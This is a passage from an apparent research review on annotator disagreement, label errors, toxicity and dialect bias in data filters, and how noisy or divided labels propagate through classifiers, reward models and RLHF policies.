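The results also depend on who judges the labels. In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, since the text gives no maximum. A third chose contradiction, because "the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected that reason. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so the label is an error according to its author but valid according to most of the others. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues let the other three annotators decide by majority, 236 labels failed instead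 of 129. But a majority vote again risks deleting a minority's labels.

An unpopular label is often not an error. Of the 100 VariErr labels with the least support from ChaosNLI's crowd, the annotators themselves judged only 35 to be errors. That is well above the 15% for all labels, but deleting unpopular labels would mostly remove ones that their annotators still defended. GPT-4, which was given the annotators' reasons, was better at finding errors. Of the 100 labels it rated least plausible, 46 were errors. *EVADE* (2025) describes a method in which language models both write the reasons and check them.

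### Splitting a label into parts

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, in the way that survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. In their model, annotator $i$ has some tendency to label item $j$ correctly on occasion $t$:

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, $\beta_j$ its difficulty, $\rho_i$ the annotator's stable habits and $\sigma_{ijt}$ the effect of the occasion, such as the annotator being tired. A logistic function converts the sum of these terms into a probability. The label is drawn at random with that probability, so some error remains even when all the terms are known.

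This version assumes one true label per item. To allow for differences of view, Chew and colleagues replace $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's own stable reading of the item. Ambiguity belongs mainly in $\beta_j$ and differences of view in $\delta_{ij}$. Mistakes can come from the annotator's habits, the occasion or the remaining random variation.

Chew and colleagues, for example, estimated how the odds of an error vary in the VariErr data, counting a label as wrong if it differed from the one whose reasons won most approval. For an average item, annotator and occasion, the odds were 0.22, a probability of 0.22/1.22, or 18%. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviations were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for occasions. An item one standard deviation harder therefore has $e^{0.74}$, or about 2.1, times the odds of an error.

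| Each change is one standard deviation | Odds of error | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything average | 0.22 | 18% |
| Harder item | 0.46 | 32% |
| Harder item, more error-prone annotator | 0.62 | 38% |
| Harder item, more error-prone annotator, worse occasion | 0.78 | 44% |

Of the named sources, the item has the largest variance, at 0.55, compared with 0.09 for annotators and 0.05 for occasions. Together, these three sources account for about 17% of the variation. The rest is remaining error, which has a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29, by the usual convention for logistic models.

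The other 83% combines slips with any considered reading that one annotator has of one item, because the fitted model has no term for $\delta_{ij}$. To separate the two, researchers would need the same people to label the same items again, but the VariErr annotators only judged their earlier answers. Chew and colleagues' two "occasions" are two ways of scoring the same answer, so their 0.22 is not evidence about fatigue. The equation also has no term for the format of the task, which can matter a lot. When Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had people judge the same chatbot answers singly and in pairs, people disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats.

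Chew and colleagues then modelled which annotators accepted whose reasons. If disagreement comes from differences of view, some pairs of people should accept each other's reasons more than their general leniency predicts. The variance for such pairings was 0.23, against 0.94 for items and 1.16 for the person judging. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual views better than a single truth, though they call this evidence, not proof. The support seems fairly weak. The large variance for judges may only mean that some are stricter than others, and in 4 of the 16 pairings annotators judged their own reasons, which people may tend to accept whatever their outlook.

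### Safety ratings by demographic group

Differences of view should be easier to find where the question is partly about values. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each rater answered 16 questions on subjects such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, including people who answered suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The other 104 rated conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were otherwise unsure.

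A company safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in only 4% was it the other way round. Random slips can't easily explain such a lopsided result. The experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed, or the company's policy may be stricter than most people's own standards. Many of the crowd's votes are label errors if the label should record the policy, but the expert's label is doubtful if it should record what the public considers unsafe.

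The evidence on demographic groups is less clear. Latine raters agreed with one another most on one measure, and White raters on two others. Agreement within a group does not show that the group judges differently from others, and each racial group had only 13 to 25 raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) models the ratings themselves. Race and gender had no clear effect separately, but they did in combination. Asian women reported fewer safety risks than Asian men, while White and South Asian women reported more than the men in their groups. A comparison of all women with all men would largely miss these differences. Because of them, the majority label on a close item can depend on whom a company recruits.

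Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere differences from rater error or badly designed questions. The DICES raters gave reasons only by ticking categories and, unlike the VariErr annotators, did not reconsider their answers.

### When a different answer is simply wrong

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, and a dataset should not preserve it as a difference of view. One VariErr premise is about people who made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence there. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, giving the reason that "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, and the reason seems to have been meant for another item. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected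 it.

A sincere label can still be invalid. In Riedler and colleagues' study, annotators reported an average confidence of about 4.7 out of 6 when they split three to two, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous. This suggests that many people on both sides meant what they said, but people can be confident and wrong. For example, someone who sincerely rates a comment as toxic after misreading a dialect word has still made a mistake.

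So anyone who wants to keep disagreement in a dataset needs to remove errors first, preferably without using agreement to identify them. Nie and colleagues' screening is a good start. They checked workers' attention only on items where more than 95% of people gave the same answer, so they did not exclude anyone for an unusual view of a disputed item. Written reasons and a later review, as in VariErr, can then catch errors in the disputed items.

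One weakness of the review is that some people withdraw their labels much more readily than others. In Chew and colleagues' analysis, the odds of withdrawing a label were about 11 times higher for an annotator one standard deviation above the average than for one the same distance below it. That estimate comes from only four people, but it suggests that stubbornness can be mistaken for a difference of view. The review also misses mistakes that come from ignorance, such as the sidewinder labelled as a horned viper, which only outside evidence can correct. When annotators disagree about a judgement, such as whether a joke is acceptable, outside evidence can correct a mistaken belief about what the joke means but may not resolve the disagreement.

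## Contested categories and the classifiers built on them

Even a unanimous label can be doubtful. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) uses the definition of toxicity from Jigsaw's scorer, Perspective API: rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Suppose a resident truthfully tells a factory's managers in an online debate that they are liars who poisoned the river. Five annotators could easily agree that the comment is rude and likely to drive the managers away, so "toxic" is the correct label under this definition. A reader could still object that the accusation is fair and should not be given such a damning label.

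That objection is about construct validity, which is whether a category measures what it is named for. A label audit can't settle it, because an audit compares labels with the dataset's own definition, and neither can kappa, which only measures agreement between annotators. Validity also depends on how people use the label. A definition based on who leaves a discussion suits a moderator who wants people to stay, but it is a less obvious guide to which web pages a language model should learn from. Developers have used toxicity scores for both purposes. The same question arises for the label "harmless" in preference data.

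### ImageNet's categories for people

The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 describe people. In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen criticised the categories for people. Some are slurs. Others depend on things that a photograph can't show, such as whether someone is a "debtor", a "snob" or a "kleptomaniac", or an assistant rather than an associate professor. One picture of a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat is labelled "snob". Crawford and Paglen conclude that no set of categories is neutral, and that deleting the offensive ones will not fix the problem.

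ImageNet's maintainers confirmed much of the narrower criticism in their own audit, which Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) describe in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. Twelve graduate students first flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people, either because the label was offensive in itself or because, like "orphan", it could offend when applied to a stranger. Crowd workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily they could form a mental image of each of the other 1,239. Only 158 averaged at least 4, and "vegetarian" and "epidemiologist" were among those that fell short. Those 158 contain about 11% of the original images of people.

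"Conversational partner" also fell short, with a score of 1.8. Yang and colleagues say that the annotators correctly labelled its photographs of people talking, but the label fits nearly any picture of a conversation. The problem with a category such as "Bahamian" is stereotyping. Search engines return the most distinctive pictures, such as people in traditional costume, annotators tend to confirm them, and a model trained on those labels learns the stereotype.

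The audit's measure also has a validity problem. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, probably because people pictured their own relatives, but neither relationship is visible in a photograph of a woman alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they used ease of imagining as a proxy for ease of recognising because psychologists already had a procedure for measuring how easily people imagine things.

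The ImageNet team planned to remove all 1,593 flagged categories, which contained 600,040 images. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the announcement as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues.

There is much less evidence about trained models. Crawford and Paglen trained a classifier, ImageNet Roulette, only on the categories for people, and it returned insulting labels for photographs that users uploaded, as they had intended. A classifier can only output the categories it was trained on, so the demonstration shows how offensive the labels are but says little about the models that people normally train on ImageNet. Most research uses the version with 1,000 classes, which includes only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. Crawford and Paglen note that ImageNet was typically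 used to recognise objects. *Excavating “Excavating AI”* (2020), a reply to their essay, objects that they treat datasets with very different origins and purposes as a single category of "training set".

Showing lasting harm would require training one model with the offensive categories and one without, then comparing how they treat people in another task. Yang and colleagues instead trained a classifier on 143 of the inoffensive categories. It correctly classified 63.8% of test images in the categories that are easy to picture and 53.0% in the others. The category "ancient" was an exception, at 89%. It should mean a person who lived in ancient times, but annotators had accepted many pictures of ancient objects, so high accuracy doesn't show that a category is valid.

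### Toxicity ratings of African American English

Research on toxicity labels goes further by tracing their effects through classifiers and filters to language models. Most of it concerns African American English (AAE), a group of dialects used by many Black Americans and some other people.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used software to estimate from wording how likely each tweet in two labelled collections was to be in African American English (AAE). This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. These correlations don't prove that annotators misjudged the dialect. The first collection came from a Twitter search for terms in a hate-speech database, and 77% of its tweets were labelled "offensive". If the search terms also have friendly uses in AAE, the search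 itself could have produced some of the correlation in that collection.

Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and separate groups of annotators. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was prompted to think about the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

| What annotators were told | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
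|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

This is the best evidence that the labels depend on how annotators understand the dialect as well as on the words. It does not show which answers are right. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and as Sap and colleagues point out, some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The table also shows that, among annotators who saw only the text, changing "you" to "anyone" in the question raised the share of "yes" answers by nearly 16 points, a larger effect than any change in what annotators knew about the author.

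A second experiment, reported in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), examined annotators' beliefs. The 641 American participants rated 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five were merely vulgar. They also completed a questionnaire on racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist (0.09), but their scores were not significantly associated with how offensive they found those posts.

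The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports the two associations side by side, but they differ greatly in size. Based on the squared correlations, beliefs account for about a third of the variation for the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for those in AAE. A second part of *Annotators with Attitudes*, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, found somewhat clearer effects for AAE, with conservative annotators rating these posts as more offensive and more racist. Even so, the choice of annotators seems to affect how much racism a dataset misses more than how heavily it penalises the dialect.

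Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Only 13% of the 641 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Even so, recruiting more Black annotators may not be enough to correct the labels.

### What classifiers learned from the labels

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection of tweets. Among test tweets in the first collection that were not labelled "offensive", the classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Not all of these tweets were innocent, since about a quarter of the collection's tweets without the "offensive" label were labelled "hate speech". But none were labelled "offensive", so the classifier had done more than copy the labels. It had apparently learned to treat signs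 of the dialect as signs of offence.

This does not show in the same classifier's overall accuracy, which was 94.3% on AAE tweets and 87.5% on white-aligned ones. Presumably annotators had labelled so many AAE tweets "offensive" that a classifier could score well by overusing that label.

When Sap and colleagues ran the classifier on 56 million other tweets, it gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, about twice the figure for white-aligned tweets. Interpreting that gap as bias requires assuming that tweets in one dialect are no ruder on average than those in the other, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The false positives in the test data don't depend on this assumption. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found gaps in the same direction with classifiers trained on five different datasets.

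Perspective API had a similar problem, giving "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95%. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites more reassuring results from tests where Jigsaw swapped identity terms in toxic and harmless sentences. For every term, Perspective ranked toxic sentences above harmless ones at least 96% of the time. But those tests concern words for groups of people, not dialect. Correct ranking also doesn't rule out inflated scores. If every sentence with a particular term scored 30 points too high, the toxic ones would still rank above the harmless ones, but a filter with a fixed threshold would delete more of the harmless ones.

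Classifiers do not have to learn the pattern this strongly. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect abuse while suppressing signals of the dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on AAE text with little effect on accuracy. Developers therefore have some control over whether training worsens faults in the labels.

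### From classifiers to filtered text

The best-known example of a filter that removed AAE used a list of "bad" words rather than annotators' labels. Google released C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, without any page that contained a word on the list. The list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the filter removed 42% of the documents that software classed as AAE and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. Only about 31% of the excluded documents belonged to groups that were largely sexual, and others were about medicine, law or same-sex marriage.

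The 42% figure should be treated with some caution because the software was trained on tweets and works less well on web pages. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of the dialect to check 1,054 C4 texts that the same software had picked out. The speakers found features of AAE in only 23% to 45% of them, and the share was lowest where the software was most confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so the 42% partly reflects spam. But Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool that detects grammatical features, such as the one in "he be driving", and every feature it detected was rarer after the word list was applied.

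The dialect is rare in C4 mainly because natural conversation in it seldom appears on web pages. Even before the word list filter, the software assigned only 0.11% of documents to AAE, and afterwards 0.07%.

### From filtered text to language models

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* predicts that models trained without the deleted pages will perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but this is an inference from page counts, and no model was trained to test it. Welbl and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by training the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and on three versions of C4 from which they had removed every document above a given Perspective score. They had each model continue each of 100,000 prompts 25 times. The last two columns of the table show how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored as toxic.

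| Training text | Documents kept | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Scores above 0.2 removed | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Scores above 0.1 removed | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Scores above 0.05 removed | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. The filter also relied on Perspective's scores, which could have exaggerated the improvement, but human raters too found the filtered models less toxic.

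Detoxified models became worse at predicting ordinary text, and Welbl and colleagues found that the decline was disproportionately large for texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. The filtering thresholds probably explain much of this. A Perspective score is meant to be a probability, so 0.2 means a one-in-five chance that a text is toxic. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, but the mildest filter removed 15%. If the scores were accurate for web pages, the great majority of the deleted documents were more likely harmless than toxic. At thresholds this low, a filter will remove a lot of text in any dialect that the classifier scores even slightly too high.

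*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested other methods, including one in which a toxicity classifier steers the model as it writes. The quality of the model's text deteriorated when the prompt was in AAE. The paper attributes this to false associations between dialect and toxicity in the labelled data. That explanation is plausible given what the classifiers had learned, but the experiment didn't test whether the annotators' judgements caused the deterioration. To test that, researchers would have to relabel the comments taking dialect into account, retrain the classifier and repeat the detoxification.

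These experiments offer some support for premise 3 (that training preserves the faults) beyond the classifiers themselves. They provide less evidence about premise 4. Filtering did change a disposition, since it made models less likely to write insults. But a model that continues AAE text badly has lost an ability, which does not by itself show that it judges the dialect's speakers differently.

### Filters in current pretraining

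Developers still filter this way. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose builders trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages on labelled text, then removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. This rule removes the same share however toxic a language's web pages are, so the labels affect only which documents are removed.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text. Thirteen were more likely to remove documents classed as AAE than those classed as white-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text. The comparison relied on the same dialect software and used documents to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8. Native speakers usually found no AAE in C4 documents in that range. The result is in the same direction as those of the earlier studies, but it may reflect how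 the filters treat song lyrics and spam as much as how they treat ordinary speech.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs) on mentions of groups of people in web pages. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women, compared with 47.3% for men. All three guardrails showed gaps in the same direction.

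These percentages are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They show which filter tends to flag those sentences, but not how often the filters flag mentions of a group. The study also gives less reason to blame annotators' labels than its summary suggests. Of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, the sexual word list caught 99.3%, but the toxicity classifier from *Dolma*, which was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, caught only 8.1%. A second classifier, HateBERT, caught 0.4%.

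The *Dolma* classifier makes mistakes. It flagged a sentence about how clinicians examine warts, which one annotator wanted to keep for the sake of people with the condition. In a sample of 500 sentences, the study's two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged. This figure is not an error rate for the filters, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The annotators were also answering a different question, since they weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of deleting it, and a toxicity label doesn't reflect the harm of deletion.

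Quality filters may matter more than toxicity filters for some kinds of language. *SLAyiNG* (2025) looked at how well a model trained on *Dolma* predicts examples of queer slang. The examples' toxicity scores had no significant correlation with the model's performance, but their quality scores did, and the model did worse on examples with low quality scores. This doesn't show that filtering caused the worse performance, because text that scores low for quality may be harder to predict even without filtering. Still, "quality" is at least as contestable a category as "toxicity", and people are less likely to be suspicious of it because of its name.

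Jigsaw will run Perspective API only until December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to score new text with it or repeat older experiments exactly. Some of its judgements will remain in use because developers have trained other classifiers to match its scores, as *Data, Data Everywhere* describes.

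### The case for filtering

Developers still have reason to filter their training data, because unfiltered web text contains a great deal of abuse, much of it about the same groups whose language the filters remove. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list, though crude, did remove many texts that native speakers considered inappropriate for a model or likely to reinforce stereotypes. However, the three speakers' agreement on what counted as a stereotype was no better than chance, with a kappa of −0.02.

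A controlled experiment in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives the clearest support for filtering. The researchers trained small language models on a collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' measured bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance about as much but did not reduce bias to the same extent, so the benefit came from removing toxic text, not from shrinking the collection. Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten text carried that model's own biases. The models were very small, so the effect may differ in size for commercial ones.

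Stranisci and colleagues cite work by Longpre and others, who found that toxicity filtering made larger models produce less unsafe output but also perform worse on standard tests.

Recent work suggests that filters deserve close attention because they are so effective. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining, word by word, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, this reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training compute for that subject by a factor of about 7,000. They also found that filtering can still work with noisy labels if the model has enough pretraining compute. This helps developers who want to remove a subject, but it helps less with the harm to speakers of a dialect whose harmless text is deleted by mistake, because a filter can succeed at its main job while consistently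 making that mistake.

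## What training does with wrong and divided labels

The effect of a wrong label depends largely on the labels of similar items, because training fits a model to all of them together. Suppose a dataset contains 100 comments that a classifier cannot tell apart, and annotators labelled 60 of them toxic. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, penalises the classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each label. If $q$ is the share of toxic labels and $p$ is the classifier's probability of "toxic", the average penalty is

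$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero when $p = q$. The classifier's prediction therefore tends towards 0.6, the share of toxic labels. The result is the same whether the other 40 labels were slips, guesses or considered judgements.

Majority voting changes the probability that a classifier learns. If 60% of people would call each comment toxic, the majority vote of five annotators will be "toxic" about 68% of the time, so a classifier trained on those votes tends towards 0.68 rather than 0.6.

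### Random and systematic errors in a classifier

Suppose annotators reverse a share $\eta$ (eta) of the labels at random. Some toxic comments lose the label and some harmless ones gain it, so the share of toxic labels becomes

$$q' = (1-\eta)q + \eta(1-q), \qquad\text{or}\qquad q' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\left(q - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, $q'$ stays on the same side of one half as $q$, so the classifier still predicts the same label, but with less confidence. For example, when 20% of labels are reversed ($\eta = 0.2$), a share of $q = 0.6$ becomes $q' = 0.56$, and a share of $q = 0.1$ becomes $q' = 0.26$.

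A filter with a lower cut-off lacks this protection. If careful annotators would call only 2% of some group of comments toxic, reversing 20% of the labels raises the share labelled toxic to 21%. That is above even the mildest threshold Welbl and colleagues used for deleting documents. The rule in *Apertus*, which deletes the highest-scoring 5%, would be safer because uniform errors do not change the order of the scores.

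Systematic errors can change which label a classifier predicts. Suppose 30% of the comments in some dialect are toxic. Annotators label all of these correctly but also label 40% of the harmless ones toxic. The share of toxic labels is then 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58, and a classifier that cannot tell the comments apart will treat the whole group as toxic. More comments with the same errors would only bring its estimate closer to 0.58. If the group makes up 5% of the dataset, these errors affect only 1.4% of all labels, so a dataset with a low overall error rate can still cause this problem.

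Errors reverse the verdict on a group of comments only if they lean in one direction, as in the dialect example, or affect more than half of the group. A higher error rate on some items is not enough, because the formula holds for each group separately. A group with 40% of its labels reversed at random still ends up on the right side of one half.

### Memorised labels

The classifier discussed so far could not tell the comments apart. A large network often can, and it may learn the wrong label for a particular item. According to *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), networks tend to learn general patterns first and fit the noisy individual items later.

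The training objective helps explain that order. Each label shifts the model in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite label. Once the model has learned the general pattern, it might give a correct label a probability of 95% and a wrong one 5%. The wrong label then shifts the model 19 times as strongly as the correct one. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why standard preference training overfits to wrong labels.

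A memorised label may affect little beyond its own item. But the wrong ImageNet labels that EVA-02 repeated belong to validation images, which it did not train on, so it had presumably learned a pattern that the annotators' mistakes followed.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation in reward models trained on answer pairs with graded labels. The more labels they replaced with random grades, the worse the models fitted their training data. With every label random, the fit barely improved during training, so there was little sign of memorisation. However, the same kind of model trained on the original labels predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of training pairs but only 29.7% of test pairs. It must have learned a good deal that applied only to the training pairs. A model has less opportunity to do this when it makes fewer passes through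 the data, and Xu and colleagues used only one pass.

### From votes to reward scores

Reward models learn from pairs of answers in much the same way. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers into a probability that an annotator prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training brings this probability towards $p$, the share of labels that prefer A. Solving for the scores gives

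$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 90% of annotators prefer A to B, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two is ln 9, or 2.20. If 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, the share favouring A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The reward model still scores A higher, but the gap falls to 1.05, less than half its original size.

Wang and colleagues checked this relationship by training a reward model on a single pair of answers. They assumed everyone really prefers the same answer and reversed 20% or 40% of the labels. The model's probability for the better answer settled near 0.8 and 0.6, as the formula predicts. A sincere 80–20 split would also have produced 0.8. If set for 20% noise, their proposed correction would treat that split as unanimous agreement.

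Unlike random errors, errors that follow a feature of the answers, such as length, can reverse the preference a reward model learns. Suppose 60% of careful annotators prefer the shorter of two answers, but a quarter of the labels come from people too hurried to read them. If the hurried annotators choose at random, the shorter answer still gets 57.5% of the labels. If they always choose the longer answer, the shorter one gets only 45%, and the reward model scores the longer one higher. The margin of error on that 45% is about three percentage points with 1,000 labels and about 0.3 points with 100,000, so collecting more labels in the same way only makes the wrong result look more certain.

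Trained reward models show some evidence of such a pattern. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested a standard reward model on pairs whose worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. Its scores had a correlation of 0.488 with length, and it ranked only 33.6% of the pairs correctly. Random guessing would get 50% right, so random label errors alone cannot explain the result. The annotators may not be at fault either, because if longer answers really were better in most training pairs, the reward model could have learned a rule that was sound for those pairs and applied it where it fails.

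### From a narrow majority to near-certainty

The next stage of training can greatly enlarge a small difference in scores. The policy learns to maximise its average reward minus the penalty weighted by β. Both Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues give the ideal solution, which makes the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ proportional to its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward:

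$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For two answers, dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose both answers start equally likely and annotators prefer A by 60 to 40. The reward gap is then 0.405. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are $e^{4.05}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A about 98% of the time. Direct preference optimisation has the same ideal solution.

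| Labels preferring A | Reward gap | A chosen at β = 1 | A chosen at β = 0.1 | A chosen at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 74% | 1.05 | 74% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last two rows show the 90% majority with and without 20% random reversals. At β = 0.1 the policy chooses A almost every time in both cases, so amplification hides the effect of random errors, but it makes systematic errors worse. If the hurried annotators in the example chose at random, the policy would give the shorter answer about 95% of the time. If they always picked the longer answer, the policy would give the longer one 88% of the time, although 60% of careful annotators preferred the shorter.

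In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that without any penalty, the ideal policy gives only the majority's answer, even when the majority is just 51–49. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, "preference collapse". It can happen even if the reward model represents the annotators perfectly. The danger has practical relevance, since the Olmo 3 team dropped the penalty in its reinforcement learning stage.

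In practice several things weaken the effect:

- The two answers rarely start equally likely. If the starting model gives B nine times as often as A, a 60–40 vote for A at β = 0.1 makes A's share about 86%, not 98%.
- Training usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution. Xiao and colleagues regard early stopping as only a partial remedy, because the solution that training is heading towards stays the same.
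- Annotators seldom judge the same pair many times, so a reward model estimates most scores from other pairs. Its gaps need not match any actual vote.
- A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.
- A chatbot has more than two possible answers. Asked to suggest a drink, it can mention both tea and coffee, and annotators may like that better than either suggestion alone.

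Xiao and colleagues also measured how far trained models departed from the proportions implied by their reward models, with zero meaning a perfect match. Standard training left a divergence of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. Replacing the penalty with one designed to preserve the proportions reduced these figures to 1.57 and 0.68, so more than half of the divergence remained in both models.

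Santurkar and others found that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. Amplifying the majority view in training would produce that pattern, but one-sided example answers or pretraining text could also produce it.

### Annotators with different aims

Pooling preferences can cause problems even when every label is sincere and correct. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects annotators' choices but is not given to the reward model. Examples include an annotator's income and an instruction to judge helpfulness rather than harmlessness.

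A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on labels from annotators who disagree provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a score named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is compared equally often.

Suppose there are three answers. Of the annotators, 60% rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

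| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares gives B the highest score, about 0.31 above A's, even though 60% of annotators rank A first and a majority therefore prefers A to each of the other answers. If all three answers start equally likely, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 produces B about 95% of the time.

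The result also depends on which comparisons are in the data. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher. B wins because everyone prefers it to C. Adding a poor answer to the dataset can therefore change which of two good answers the policy gives.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this failure to choose the head-to-head winner as a known weakness of Borda count. A developer might still reasonably prefer B because it has broader support. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of annotators rank A last. The review also cites a warning from Dai and Fleisig about the comparison with elections. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers, which change during training.

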